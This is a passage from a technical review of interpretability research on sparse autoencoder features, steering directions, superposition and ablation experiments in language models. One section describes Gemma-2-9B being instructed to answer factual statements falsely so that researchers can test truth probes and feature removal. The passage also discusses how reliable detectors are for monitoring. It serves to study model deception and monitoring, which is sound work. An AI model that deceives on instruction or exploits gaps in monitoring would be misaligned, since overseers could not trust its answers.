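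Sadeghi and Becker predicted most of this with a formula in which only the part of the push along the difference of means, Δμ, has any effect. The predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 to 1.00, but their sizes matched less well. On Gemma, the formula predicted that a direction near the best detector would have 33 per cent of Δμ's effect on truthfulness, and it had 64 per cent. When they removed an instruction from Gemma's prompt, the effect of Δμ fell by two thirds, and the near-detector direction steered 1.3 times as strongly as Δμ. So Δμ is usually the better choice for steering, but not always.

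*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) makes a similar comparison on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. Results again improved steadily from the detector towards the difference of means.

### Measuring a concept and changing it

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) derive another reason, besides noise, for using different directions. It comes from the last step of a language model, where the probability of a word is proportional to exp(h·u), with h the vector for the context and u the vector for the word. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore h·(u_queen − u_king). If other pairs such as "woman" and "man" differ in the same direction, that direction, m, measures gender.

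To change gender and nothing else, one needs a direction q that raises h·m but leaves the measurement of every independent concept unchanged. For each such concept, with measuring direction m′, this requires

q·m > 0 and q·m′ = 0

Suppose gender has the measuring direction (1, 0) and French versus English has (0.6, 0.8). A push of length 1 along (1, 0) raises the gender score by 1 and the French score by 0.6. A push of the same length along (0.8, −0.6) raises the gender score by 0.8 and does not change the French score.

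Park and colleagues show that the measuring and intervening directions coincide under a suitable way of measuring lengths and angles, which they call the causal inner product. They estimate it from the covariance of the word vectors u, which gives q = Cov(u)⁻¹m. Here the inverse covariance turns the measuring direction m into the intervening direction q, whereas in Haufe and colleagues' formula it turns a signal into a detector. The formulas are consistent because Park and colleagues' uses the variation of word vectors across the vocabulary, while Haufe and colleagues' uses the variation of activations across prompts.

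They tested 27 concepts on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model and found a consistent direction for all but one, the relation between a thing and its part. In the context "Long live the", adding enough of the gender direction made "queen" the most likely next word. Across their test contexts, adding this direction did not change the odds of "King" over "king".

Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. Under the estimated inner product, unrelated concepts are nearly at right angles, as the theory requires. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, argues that this happens practically everywhere, even where it should not. The objection affects the choice of inner product but not the algebra that separates measuring from intervening.

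The result covers only the final layer, where the measuring direction is also the gradient g for the choice between "queen" and "king". Pushing the activation along this direction must change that choice, and the only drawback is the side effects. In the middle of a model, where Li's autoencoder is applied, a detector's direction need not match g, so its effect can be zero.

The choice of intervention also matters. A researcher who adds a vector to an activation must choose the vector's length and sign, while projecting out a direction depends on neither. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes from such differences that the hypothesis that models represent concepts linearly is several related claims.

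### Thresholds, ceilings and either-or logic

In the 20-feature example, the effects add up. Real models also contain components that respond only when their input is above a certain level, or that stop responding to further increases. For example, a neuron with a ReLU and a negative bias outputs zero until its weighted input exceeds a threshold, and an attention weight can't rise above 1 because of the softmax.

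Suppose again that each of the twenty features adds 0.2 to a sum S, which ranges from 0 to 4, and that a later neuron computes its output from S. The percentages below are shares of the neuron's full output.

| Output of the neuron | Insert 1 of 20 | Insert 10 | Remove 1 of 20 | Remove 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (additive) | 5% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| max(0, S − 3) (threshold) | 0% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
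| min(S, 1) (ceiling) | 20% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With a threshold, inserting even ten perfect detectors has no effect, but removing one from the full set has four times the effect it would have if the effects simply added. With a ceiling, the pattern is reversed. Comparing a group's joint effect with the sum of its features' single effects can help tell these cases apart. The two are equal when the effects add. When features are inserted starting from zero, the joint effect is larger than the sum if there is a threshold and smaller if there is a ceiling.

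The AND and OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda describe are the extreme cases. Raising the threshold to 3.8 means that the neuron needs all twenty features, and lowering the ceiling to 0.2 means that any one is enough. For two features a and b, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, the OR gate is

a OR b = a + b − ab

An OR gate with two features computes a + b − ab. If both features are present, removing a leaves the output at 1 because the loss of a and the loss of −ab cancel. Removing both takes the output to 0. In an OR gate with twenty features, all present, removing any nineteen changes nothing. A researcher who didn't know which features belonged together would have to search more than a million combinations.

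Philosophers of causation call this overdetermination. In the example Mueller uses, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken it, so removing one throw at a time reveals no cause. Like Heimersheim and Nanda, Mueller therefore recommends testing insertion as well as removal.

Mueller also concedes that several causes of one effect in a neural network often add up, in which case a sensitive enough single test would detect each of them. As of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Models do have backup components that take over when another component fails, but these don't qualify as simultaneous causes, because a backup has little effect until the first component is gone. So when a perfect detector has almost no causal effect, it is at least as plausible that it contributes a small share of a sum as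 that it is one input to an OR gate.

A feature can also affect other parts of the model without changing the answer. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, neuron A can strongly affect neuron B, and B can strongly affect the output, while A has little overall effect on the output because it also triggers something that offsets B's effect.

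Marks and colleagues traced how the small Pythia-70M model continues a numbered list by searching for features that change its final answer. Their circuit contained a feature for "next in sequence" with nothing leading into it. Mueller reran their method, measuring effects on that feature instead of on the answer, and found a chain of earlier features, from ones that detect particular numbers to ones that detect rising sequences. The original search had missed these features, although they help to produce a feature that changes the answer.

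### Superposition and shared directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition does occur in small networks. Their network compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions and tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The column W_i is the direction of feature i. The inputs are synthetic, and each feature is zero most of the time. Without the ReLU, the network stores only the most important features, as many as it has dimensions. With the ReLU and sufficiently sparse inputs, it stores more features than it has dimensions.

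When the network has to fit five features into two dimensions and each feature is zero 90 per cent of the time, the five directions form a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. If all directions have length 1 and one feature has the value 1, its two neighbours appear to have the value 0.31 and the other two features −0.81. Elhage and colleagues call this false activity interference. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a negative bias can remove the small positive ones. The network also often stores two features as an antipodal pair, in opposite directions along the same line.

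Small overlaps matter much more when many features change together. Suppose twenty decoder directions of length 1 each have a component of 0.2 along the same direction d, and their remaining components are at right angles to one another. Each direction is 78 degrees from d, and any two have a cosine of only 0.04, so they look almost unrelated. Suppose also that the later layers respond only to movement along d, and that y changes by 1 for each unit of movement. If all twenty activations rise by 1, each feature adds 0.2 to y and together they add 4, as in the earlier example.

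The components along d add up, while the remaining parts point in different directions and add up more slowly. The total change, which is the difference of means, therefore has a cosine of 0.67 with d, compared with 0.2 for each single feature. Projecting out d eliminates the entire effect on the answer but removes only 4 per cent of each decoder direction's squared length. Every feature could still be an almost perfect detector afterwards.

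### An audit with known ground truth

In a toy model, unlike a trained language model, we know the true features and can check an autoencoder against them. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained the toy network of Elhage and colleagues to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions, with each feature zero 95 per cent of the time. The network stored the 22 most important features and dropped the other ten. Bal then trained autoencoders on the compressed activations, each with 128 features, which Bal calls atoms to distinguish them from the toy model's features.

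The main comparison is between an autoencoder that allows 4 active atoms at a time and a degraded one that allows 13. The first is the good one because it had an atom for each of the 22 true features whose decoder direction matched that feature with a cosine of at least 0.90. The degraded one had such an atom for only about 11 per cent of the features on average. But its reconstruction error was roughly a thirtieth as large, so a researcher who chose by reconstruction error would have picked the wrong autoencoder.

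For each true feature, Bal took the atom with the closest decoder direction and ran two tests. In the first, Bal switched on only that feature, set the atom to zero, and divided the drop in the feature's output by the average movement of all the other outputs. This ratio is the atom's ablation specificity. In the second, Bal left the feature off and forced the atom on. Bal calls an atom causally inert if it never fires when its feature is present, since setting it to zero then has no effect.

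| | Good autoencoder | Degraded autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| First run: inert, among all 22 matches | 2 (9%) | 17 (77%) |
| First run: median ablation specificity | 168.8 | 0 |
| Rerun: matches with a cosine of at least 0.90 | 22 | 18 |
| Rerun: inert among those | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Rerun: correlation of cosine with log specificity | 0.859 | 0.471 |

In the first run, the correlation between cosine and the logarithm of specificity was 0.657 across both autoencoders. A close geometric match therefore makes a causal effect more likely but doesn't guarantee one, since the two inert atoms in the good autoencoder had cosines above 0.9999.

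The 77 per cent is a share of all 22 matches, although Bal's abstract presents it as a share of the features that pass the 0.90 bar. Bal names only one of the 17 inert features as having passed. In the rerun, which used the same design with stricter control of randomness, 17 per cent of the features that passed were inert. The degraded autoencoder was also much less degraded in the rerun, since it matched 18 of the 22 features. The good autoencoder's figure was 9 per cent in both runs, but this represents only two atoms.

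Bal distinguishes two ways an atom can fail. It is read-inert if its encoder never selects it for the feature, which makes it useless for monitoring. It is write-inert if forcing it on does not move the feature, which makes it useless for steering. In the rerun, all five inert cases were read-inert but not write-inert, and all came from antipodal pairs. For example, true features 1 and 8 lay on the same line with opposite signs, and the good autoencoder had only one atom for that line. The atom fired every time feature 1 was present but never for feature 8, because the encoder passes only positive values. When Bal forced the atom to a negative value, feature 8's output rose 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. This shows that the direction can affect feature 8, but the autoencoder's code never produces this effect in normal operation because an atom can't take a negative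 value.

These cases are the reverse of Li's best detector, which fires at the right time but barely changes the answer. They support the general point that an atom's encoder and decoder can succeed or fail independently, but they don't show how often a perfect detector has no effect.

Such a model could hardly show that, because it only reconstructs its input and so has no conclusion to derive. The activations that the autoencoder reads pass through just one more step, the ReLU output, so no later layers can combine the features or make up for a missing one. The model's features occur independently, whereas those of a language model often occur together. Bal's ablation test also presents one feature at a time, so it never tests the case where twenty features share a decision. Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

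Bal also tried the audit on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts defined by example sentences. Only seven concepts had a matching atom, even after Bal lowered the required cosine to 0.5, and one of those seven atoms never fired. Seven matches are far too few to estimate a rate. The model's true features are also unknown, so the directions used for matching were themselves differences of means.

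## Experiments on single sparse autoencoder features

A trained language model comes with no list of true features to check an autoencoder against. The nearest substitute is a feature that fires on one particular word, because anyone can see whether the word is in the text.

### Features for a single word

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million features from six models for features of this kind. They found 364 in GPT-2 small, including features for "Manhattan" and "triangle". The first layer contained 331 of the 364.

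The removal experiments tested features whose decoder direction pointed clearly towards the embedding of a single token. Each feature was set to zero wherever it was active, and the change in that token's logit was compared with the change from removing controls, which were other features of similar strength from the same autoencoder. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven pairings of a model with a set of autoencoders, removing a single-token feature lowered the logit significantly more than removing a control did.

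An effect can be statistically significant but tiny. On Gemma-2-2B, with the published GemmaScope autoencoders, the median change was 0.0024 logits. Across all the models, 58 per cent of the features for numbers changed the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 13 per cent of those for content nouns.

The test is also easy to pass. If a feature fires when the model reads "Manhattan", the logit of "Manhattan" at that point measures the model's tendency to repeat the word, not its answer to a question about Manhattan. Part of the effect comes from choosing decoder directions that resemble the token's embedding. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing the ordinary features with the most similar directions lowered the logit by 1.3 on average, compared with 1.9 for the single-word features. The single-word features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers where Cho and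 colleagues made this comparison.

They then tested whether the model still represented the word after the removal. They read the residual stream at the same layer through the logit lens and counted how often the token stayed within twice its earlier rank. A high value of this rank recovery means the removal did little, and the measure differs from the recovery of a decision.

| Model and autoencoders | Layers with a significant effect | Median change in logit | Rank recovery |
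|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 96% |

Cho and colleagues conclude that LlamaScope features are locally redundant, meaning that other features make up for a missing one, while the model depends more on the features of the other two families, GemmaScope and BatchTopK. But they tested LlamaScope only on the two Llama-type models and the other families only on Gemma models, so the contrast could equally come from the models, although their abstract presents it as a difference between autoencoders on the same base model. Only GemmaScope and BatchTopK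 share a model. On Gemma-3-1B, rank recovery averages 91 per cent for GemmaScope and 68 for BatchTopK, but the two averages cover different sets of words. When Cho and colleagues paired features from the two families that stood for the same word at the same layer, the difference almost disappeared, with rank recovery of 66 per cent for GemmaScope and 68 for BatchTopK over 627 pairs from two Gemma models.

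Rank is also a coarse measure, because a token's logit can fall a lot without changing the token's rank if it started well above the others. The LlamaScope features on Llama-3.1-8B, for example, have the highest rank recovery and by far the largest median drop in logit.

The matched pairs give good evidence that the choice of autoencoder matters. Removing the BatchTopK feature disturbed the logit-lens readings at later layers almost twice as much as removing the GemmaScope feature for the same word. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the feature for "al" lowered its logit by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. The two features may fire on slightly different text, since one is automatically described as "the word et" and the other as the abbreviation "et al.", but this difference also comes from the autoencoders, because the model is the same. The two autoencoder families agreed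 on how many later layers a feature affects for 93 per cent of the pairs from code and mathematics, but for only 29 per cent of the function words.

The effect of removing a feature also depends on its layer. In the Gemma models, removing a feature in a late layer lowered the token's final logit far more than removing one in an early layer, but early removals caused more disturbance in the layers before the output. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't fit this pattern, since its average drop was largest at layer 1 (1.83 logits) and fell to 0.11 by layer 30.

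### Features for an answer that the model works out

A feature for a word represents a copy of the input. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested features for who receives an object, which GPT-2 small has to infer. The prompts have the form "When Tom and Mary went to the [place], Tom gave a [object] to", and the right answer is the name that appears only once. Munigety trained an autoencoder on the last token's residual stream at layer 9. It had 1,024 features, of which about 87 were active at a time.

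Each of the sixteen names in the prompts had a feature that fired strongly when that name was the answer (average activation 30 to 52) and weakly when it was the name of the giver (0 to 7). The ten most selective features all had an AUC of 1.00 as detectors, but the negative examples in that test didn't contain the name at all, so a feature that responded to the name in any role would also have scored well. The difference in activation between the two roles is better evidence that these features represent the answer.

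When a feature's name was the answer to the prompt, removing that feature reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by an average of 0.67 logits. Removing it had almost no effect on other prompts. The normal lead is about 3.7 logits, so one feature accounts for roughly 18 per cent of it. That share is much larger than Li found for the best detector of a conclusion, but far too small to change the answer.

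Munigety also removed fifteen of the features together. The average lead fell from 3.71 to 3.33 logits, and the model still chose the right name on 98.4 per cent of prompts. The ten most selective features belong to ten different names, so on any one prompt most of the removed features had nothing to do with the answer. The small drop is therefore weak evidence that the model keeps many copies of the answer. Removing the one feature that matches the answer leaves about four fifths of the lead, which is better evidence of redundancy. The remaining lead could come from other features at the same token, or from later attention heads that fetch the name again from earlier in the prompt.

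More selective features did not have larger effects. For each of the ten features, Munigety divided the average activation when the name was the answer by the average when it was the giver. The feature for "Sid" had a ratio of 321 and an effect of 0.34 logits, while the one for "Jane" had a ratio of 19 and an effect of 1.16. The correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56, but with only ten features, a correlation of this size would occur by chance nearly one time in ten. The data don't establish that high selectivity predicts smaller effects, but they give no reason to rank features by it. The ratio is also a poor guide in principle, because it becomes very large whenever the feature is almost inactive in the giver's role, whereas the effect depends on the difference between the two activations and on the decoder direction.

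The effects were also less stable than the activations. When Munigety changed the wording to "it was Tom who handed a [object] to", the features still fired at 27 to 44 on average and had an AUC of 1.00. But their average effect fell from 0.89 logits (measured on the original wording for this comparison) to 0.42. The effect of the "Sid" feature fell from 0.85 to 0.08, while that of the "Mary" feature fell only from 0.92 to 0.74. Patching the main attention head for this task still recovered 0.96 of the decision, compared with 1.02 before. The model was evidently still solving the task in much the same way, but less of the solution passed through these features.

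### The same feature in different contexts

Removing a feature always moves the residual stream along the same line, because the feature's decoder direction is fixed. But later layers may turn that movement into different changes in the output, depending on the prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to measure how much these changes differ. They applied it to three kinds of autoencoder at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features.

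For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active. In each context they ran the model twice from the autoencoder's reconstruction, once complete and once without the feature, so that the reconstruction error could not influence the comparison. The difference between the two sets of logits is a vector Δ with one entry per vocabulary item. The vectors from all the contexts form a cloud, and scaling each one to length 1 leaves only its direction u. The simplest summary of the cloud is the average agreement between pairs of directions:

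C = average of u_i · u_k over all pairs of different contexts

C is 1 if removing the feature always changes the logits in the same proportions, and close to 0 if the changes are unrelated. A feature with a high C has one consistent effect direction, which Hoang and colleagues call a directed ray. When they found no ray, they looked for other patterns, such as a cloud within a low-dimensional subspace.

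Hoang and colleagues compared two groups of features. Value-like features carry a stable piece of knowledge, such as the country a city belongs to. The researchers found these with a trained mask that selects which features to exchange so that the model gives another city's country. Pointer-like features support an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. To find these, the researchers used two synthetic tasks (copying and labelling), a task with rules about invented words, and a translation task that also draws on stored vocabulary. They kept the features that were active on at least 90 per cent of each task's examples.

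| Features | Number analysed | One consistent direction | A few directions | Diffuse | No pattern identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all autoencoders | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 277 | 441 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 452 | 759 |

The pointer-like total counts a feature once for each task in which it appears. The table leaves out some patterns that a few value-like features fit. Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features, or 0.2 per cent, had one consistent direction. Depending on the autoencoder, between 14 and 36 per cent of value-like features had effects that varied within a few dimensions, compared with about 1 per cent of pointer-like features.

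This is expected for the pointer-like features, because a feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise different logits each time. The lack of a common direction is therefore little evidence of how important such a feature is. Hoang and colleagues showed that these features matter by removing each task's features together at the last token, this time keeping the reconstruction error in place. On prompts that the intact model had answered correctly, removing nine TopK features cut accuracy on the labelling task to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent. The selected features did more damage than the controls in all twelve combinations of task and autoencoder.

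The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the autoencoder. On the task with invented rules, removing 78 ReLU features left accuracy at 71 per cent, while removing 20 Matryoshka features reduced it to 18 per cent. Because the model, layer and task were the same, the difference must come from how each autoencoder divides the activation into features and which of those features met the selection rule. Hoang and colleagues did not report the accuracy after removing each feature alone, so the results don't show whether one of the nine or twenty features caused most of the loss.

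These findings have limited bearing on Li's result. A conclusion such as "escalate" should always favour the same action, so it is closer to a value than to a pointer. But if a feature's effect varies with the context, the feature could push towards "escalate" in one prompt and away from it in another. An average close to zero over twelve instances could then hide sizeable effects on individual prompts.

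### Features that an output does not use

A weak effect may also have a simpler explanation: the output doesn't depend on the information at all. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) found a clear case outside language in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*. Their model, PolarBERT, is a small transformer that processes light pulses from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. It condenses each event into one vector of 256 numbers, which a final component, the direction head, uses to predict where the particle came from. The head has no other input, so information can't bypass an intervention by another route.

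The autoencoder for this vector had 1,024 features, with 16 active per event on average. One feature fires on bright events with little noise and separates them from dim, noisy ones with an AUC of 0.91. The AUC was still 0.79 after the researchers matched the two groups on pulse count, total charge and several other properties. Removing this feature raised the average error of the predicted direction by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for unrelated features with similar firing rates. For scale, replacing the whole vector with its average moved the prediction by 56 degrees.

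If the head used this information through many features at once, removing all of them should have a large effect. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues therefore removed 194 features whose activity falls as events get noisier, and separately 135 whose activity rises. Neither removal changed the prediction much. The same was true in three more autoencoders, trained in the same way from different random starting points, except that in one of them removing the features whose activity falls with noise changed the output by about 10 degrees. They trace this to a feature in that group that is essential to the reconstruction but does not pass their tests as a detector of clean events. Replacing feature values in noisy events with values typical of clean events had no effect either.

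The direction head did depend strongly on a feature that was a poor detector. This feature's average activation rises with the total charge of an event, but it does not separate bright events from dim ones reliably enough to pass the same tests. Setting it to zero raised the error by 11 to 15 degrees. Raising it above its natural value also made the predictions worse, so the head does not use higher values as a sign of a brighter event. The head seems to need this feature at its usual level to process the vector as a whole correctly.

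Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a second head on the same vectors to estimate how wrong the predicted direction was, and its output did depend on the feature for bright, clean events. A feature that has no effect on one output can therefore still affect another. In Li's experiment, clamping the best detector alone did nothing, but clamping it together with other features shifted the decision, so the language model was using the conclusion. In the neutrino model, neither the single feature nor the group affected the direction head.

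### How a dictionary divides one cause

When a group of features has an effect but its individual members do not, the autoencoder may have split the effect among them. This can happen in three ways, each of which gives different results in a removal experiment.

In feature splitting, a dictionary has several narrow features that fire on different inputs, instead of the one broad feature a researcher expected. Munigety's autoencoder showed something similar. It had a separate feature for each name in its training prompts, but for eight names it had never seen, it used three features, one of which fired most strongly for "Anna", "Mark", "Tim" and "Kate". Splitting makes a feature's effect look weak when averaged over all prompts, because the feature is inactive on most of them. On a prompt where it fires, its effect can be as large as that of the broad feature.

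Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in their work on features for the first letter of a word, follows from the reward for sparse codes. Suppose the direction p stands for "starts with S" and the direction c for whatever else is special about the word "short", with both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is then p + c. A dictionary can represent it in two ways:

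p + c = 1 × p + 1 × c

p + c = √2 × (p + c)/√2

A sparse autoencoder can represent the word "short" with two features whose activity totals 2, or with one feature whose activity is 1.41. Both options reconstruct the activation equally well, so training favours the single feature because its activity is lower. As a result, the feature for "short" also carries the information about the first letter, and the feature for "starts with S" has zero activation on that word. Removing the "starts with S" feature therefore has no effect on "short".

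A feature that detects a conclusion perfectly but has almost no effect suggests what one might call sharding, in which several features fire on the same inputs and each contributes part of the same causal effect. The twenty features with an effect of 0.2 each are an idealised case. Splitting and absorption don't explain such a feature, because a split or absorbed feature misses some of the inputs on which it should fire, which lowers its AUC.

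The neutrino model provides a real example. In most of the autoencoders, a single feature carried the brightness-related information that the direction head depends on, but in one autoencoder two features carried it jointly. The autoencoders shared the same model and data and differed only in the random starting point of their training, so the model cannot have caused the split.

Cho and colleagues varied the autoencoder more systematically. They used TopK autoencoders for layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B and removed single-word features as before. A TopK autoencoder allows a fixed number k of features to be active at once.

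| Active features allowed (k) | Average drop in logit | k × drop |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.152 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 0.094 | 4.7 |
| 75 | 0.060 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 3.6 |

The average effect of a feature falls to about a quarter as k rises fourfold, and the product in the last column stays fairly constant. This is what we would expect if a fixed total effect were divided among more features. But the evidence comes from only four autoencoders, and the trend across individual features is very weak (a rank correlation of 0.08). JumpReLU autoencoders, in which each feature has its own threshold and the number of active features is not fixed, showed no trend. Their average drop was about 0.04 whether 14 or 95 features were active, so having more active features does not by itself make each one weaker.

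Li's autoencoder also had a fixed budget, set at 32. That choice may explain some of the spread Li found over 10 to 30 features. Repeating the clamping with budgets of 8 and 128 could test this. The budget is unlikely to explain all of the spread, because the difference-of-means direction, which does not depend on any autoencoder, reproduced only about 39 per cent of the effect of the whole token, although a better single direction might exist.

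### Neurons as the units

Researchers can also separate the model's contribution from the dictionary's by studying MLP neurons, which are part of the model itself. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, the same form as a feature's contribution. Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because a single one often responds to seemingly unrelated things, but several groups returned to them in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

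In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. He also argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. In image models, he found that when a network has too few neurons, they take on broader jobs, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones.

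If he is right, there is less reason to think that unrelated concepts interfere with each other, but a neuron with a single clear function can still be one of many that contribute to an answer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that in the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Yet they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was spread across many neurons but still readable.

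One of their examples also shows that the inputs that activate a neuron can be a poor guide to its effect. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John".

Models also need many neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, studied a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in those blocks, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. That still leaves 320 neurons per layer for every token, as inneratom-ai (2026) notes in a pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The reply applied the same loss limit to 23 models. In the Gemma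 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 38 per cent in the smallest model to 22 per cent in the largest, while the number kept per token rose about twentyfold. These counts cover everything the model does to predict a token, so they are an upper bound on the neurons behind any single conclusion, and the true number may be far lower.

A concept's causal effect can also be spread over many neurons and still lie along a single shared direction, because each neuron can add a little along that direction, as the twenty features did in the earlier example.

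## Experiments on groups of features and on whole directions

If many features each push a little along one shared direction, removing that direction should change the answer about as much as removing all of those features. Tiwari and colleagues measured the smallest number of features whose removal matches the effect of removing a direction. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False".

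Tiwari and colleagues took the direction from an existing truth probe. To reproduce it, they fitted the activations at the last token of the prompt, at layer 20 of 42, as a function of two labels: whether the statement was true and whether it contained a negation. The part that varies with truth is the direction w, which separates true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. Because the fit predicts activations from labels, w is closer to a signal pattern than to a detector trained to cancel noise. They left out a logistic probe, although it was also accurate, because its 30 most heavily weighted features changed almost completely when one training setting changed.

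### Sixteen features against a whole direction

They then split the activations into the 16,384 features of a published autoencoder and ranked the features in two ways:

alignment of feature i = |w · v_i|

sensitivity to feature i = average of |∂M / ∂f_i|

Here v_i is the feature's decoder direction, f_i is its activation, and M is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". Raising f_i by 1 adds v_i to the stream, so the sensitivity is the average of |v_i · g|, where g is the gradient of M. One ranking compares each decoder direction with the probe, and the other compares it with the directions the later layers respond to. Neither ranking accounts for how strongly the feature fires.

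The two lists share 2 of their top 16 features, 12 of their top 100 and 22 of their top 200. These overlaps are far larger than the 0.02, 0.6 and 2.4 features expected by chance, but nearly nine tenths of the features at each cutoff are not shared. Across all features, the rank correlation is 0.10.

Tiwari and colleagues removed sets of 16 features by subtracting their contributions from the stream, and compared this with projecting out w. A flip means that M changed sign. The percentages are averages over five runs of 600 statements each.

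| What they removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% | – |
| 16 activation-aware features | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features with the highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips don't come from a general breakdown. The number of flips also didn't simply increase with the size of the intervention. Removing the shared features flipped twice as many answers as removing the best-aligned ones, even though the shared features made up only 5.7 per cent of the activation's length and the best-aligned ones made up 13.9 per cent.

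A mask selects the activation-aware features by giving each feature a weight a_i between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights so that the sum of a_i f_i (w · v_i) reproduces the probe's score with as few features as possible. Training doesn't use the model's answers, yet the mask's top 16 features flip almost as many answers as the whole direction. Only 3 of them are among the 16 features best aligned with the probe. The probe therefore helps to find features with a causal effect, provided that the ranking accounts for how active they are.

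It is less clear why the shared features do better than either list alone. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that these features are both active and aligned, but the sensitivity ranking doesn't select for activity (its correlation with average activation is 0.07). They also describe the probe's score and the model's behaviour as moving in opposite ways. This is true of the best-aligned and shared sets, but the activation-aware set moved both the most.

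The result is better evidence about what makes this model output "True" than about deception. Before any intervention, the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 sampled statements, and 40 per cent of its answers were correct despite the instruction to lie. Removing the 16 shared features changed 86 of the 710 "True" answers to "False" and 4 of the other 90 answers to "True". Accuracy fell to 33 per cent, so the intervention did not make the model more honest.

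The groups of features kept the same order of effect, but the gaps between them changed. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, removing 28 shared features flipped 12.2 per cent of answers, while removing 28 features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 8.5 per cent. The effect also varied by subject and wording. Among statements without a negation, removing 16 shared features flipped the answers for 24 per cent of those about Spanish–English translations and none of those about animal classes. Among negated statements about animal classes, it flipped 14 per cent.

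### Why the effect peaks and then falls

Removing more features does not always flip more answers. Using longer lists, Tiwari and colleagues obtained up to 126 shared features and removed them cumulatively, in order of importance. The share of flipped answers rose to 31 per cent at 96 features and then fell to 10 per cent at 126.

Both rankings use absolute values, so they mix features that push towards "True" with features that push towards "False". Suppose M is +2 for some statement, and removing ten features lowers it to −1, which changes the answer from "True" to "False". If the next five features together contribute −2, removing them too raises M to +1, and the answer is "True" again.

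The averages fit this explanation. M fell from 2.28 to 0.10 after 96 removals and returned to 1.87 after 126. Its average absolute value stayed between 1.7 and 2.8, so the model was still giving clear answers. Removing the first 96 features lowered M by 2.18, or about 0.02 per feature, while removing the last 30 raised it by 1.77, or about 0.06 per feature. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the features responsible for the effect are near the top of the ranking, but on these averages the features near the bottom have larger net effects per feature, in the opposite direction.

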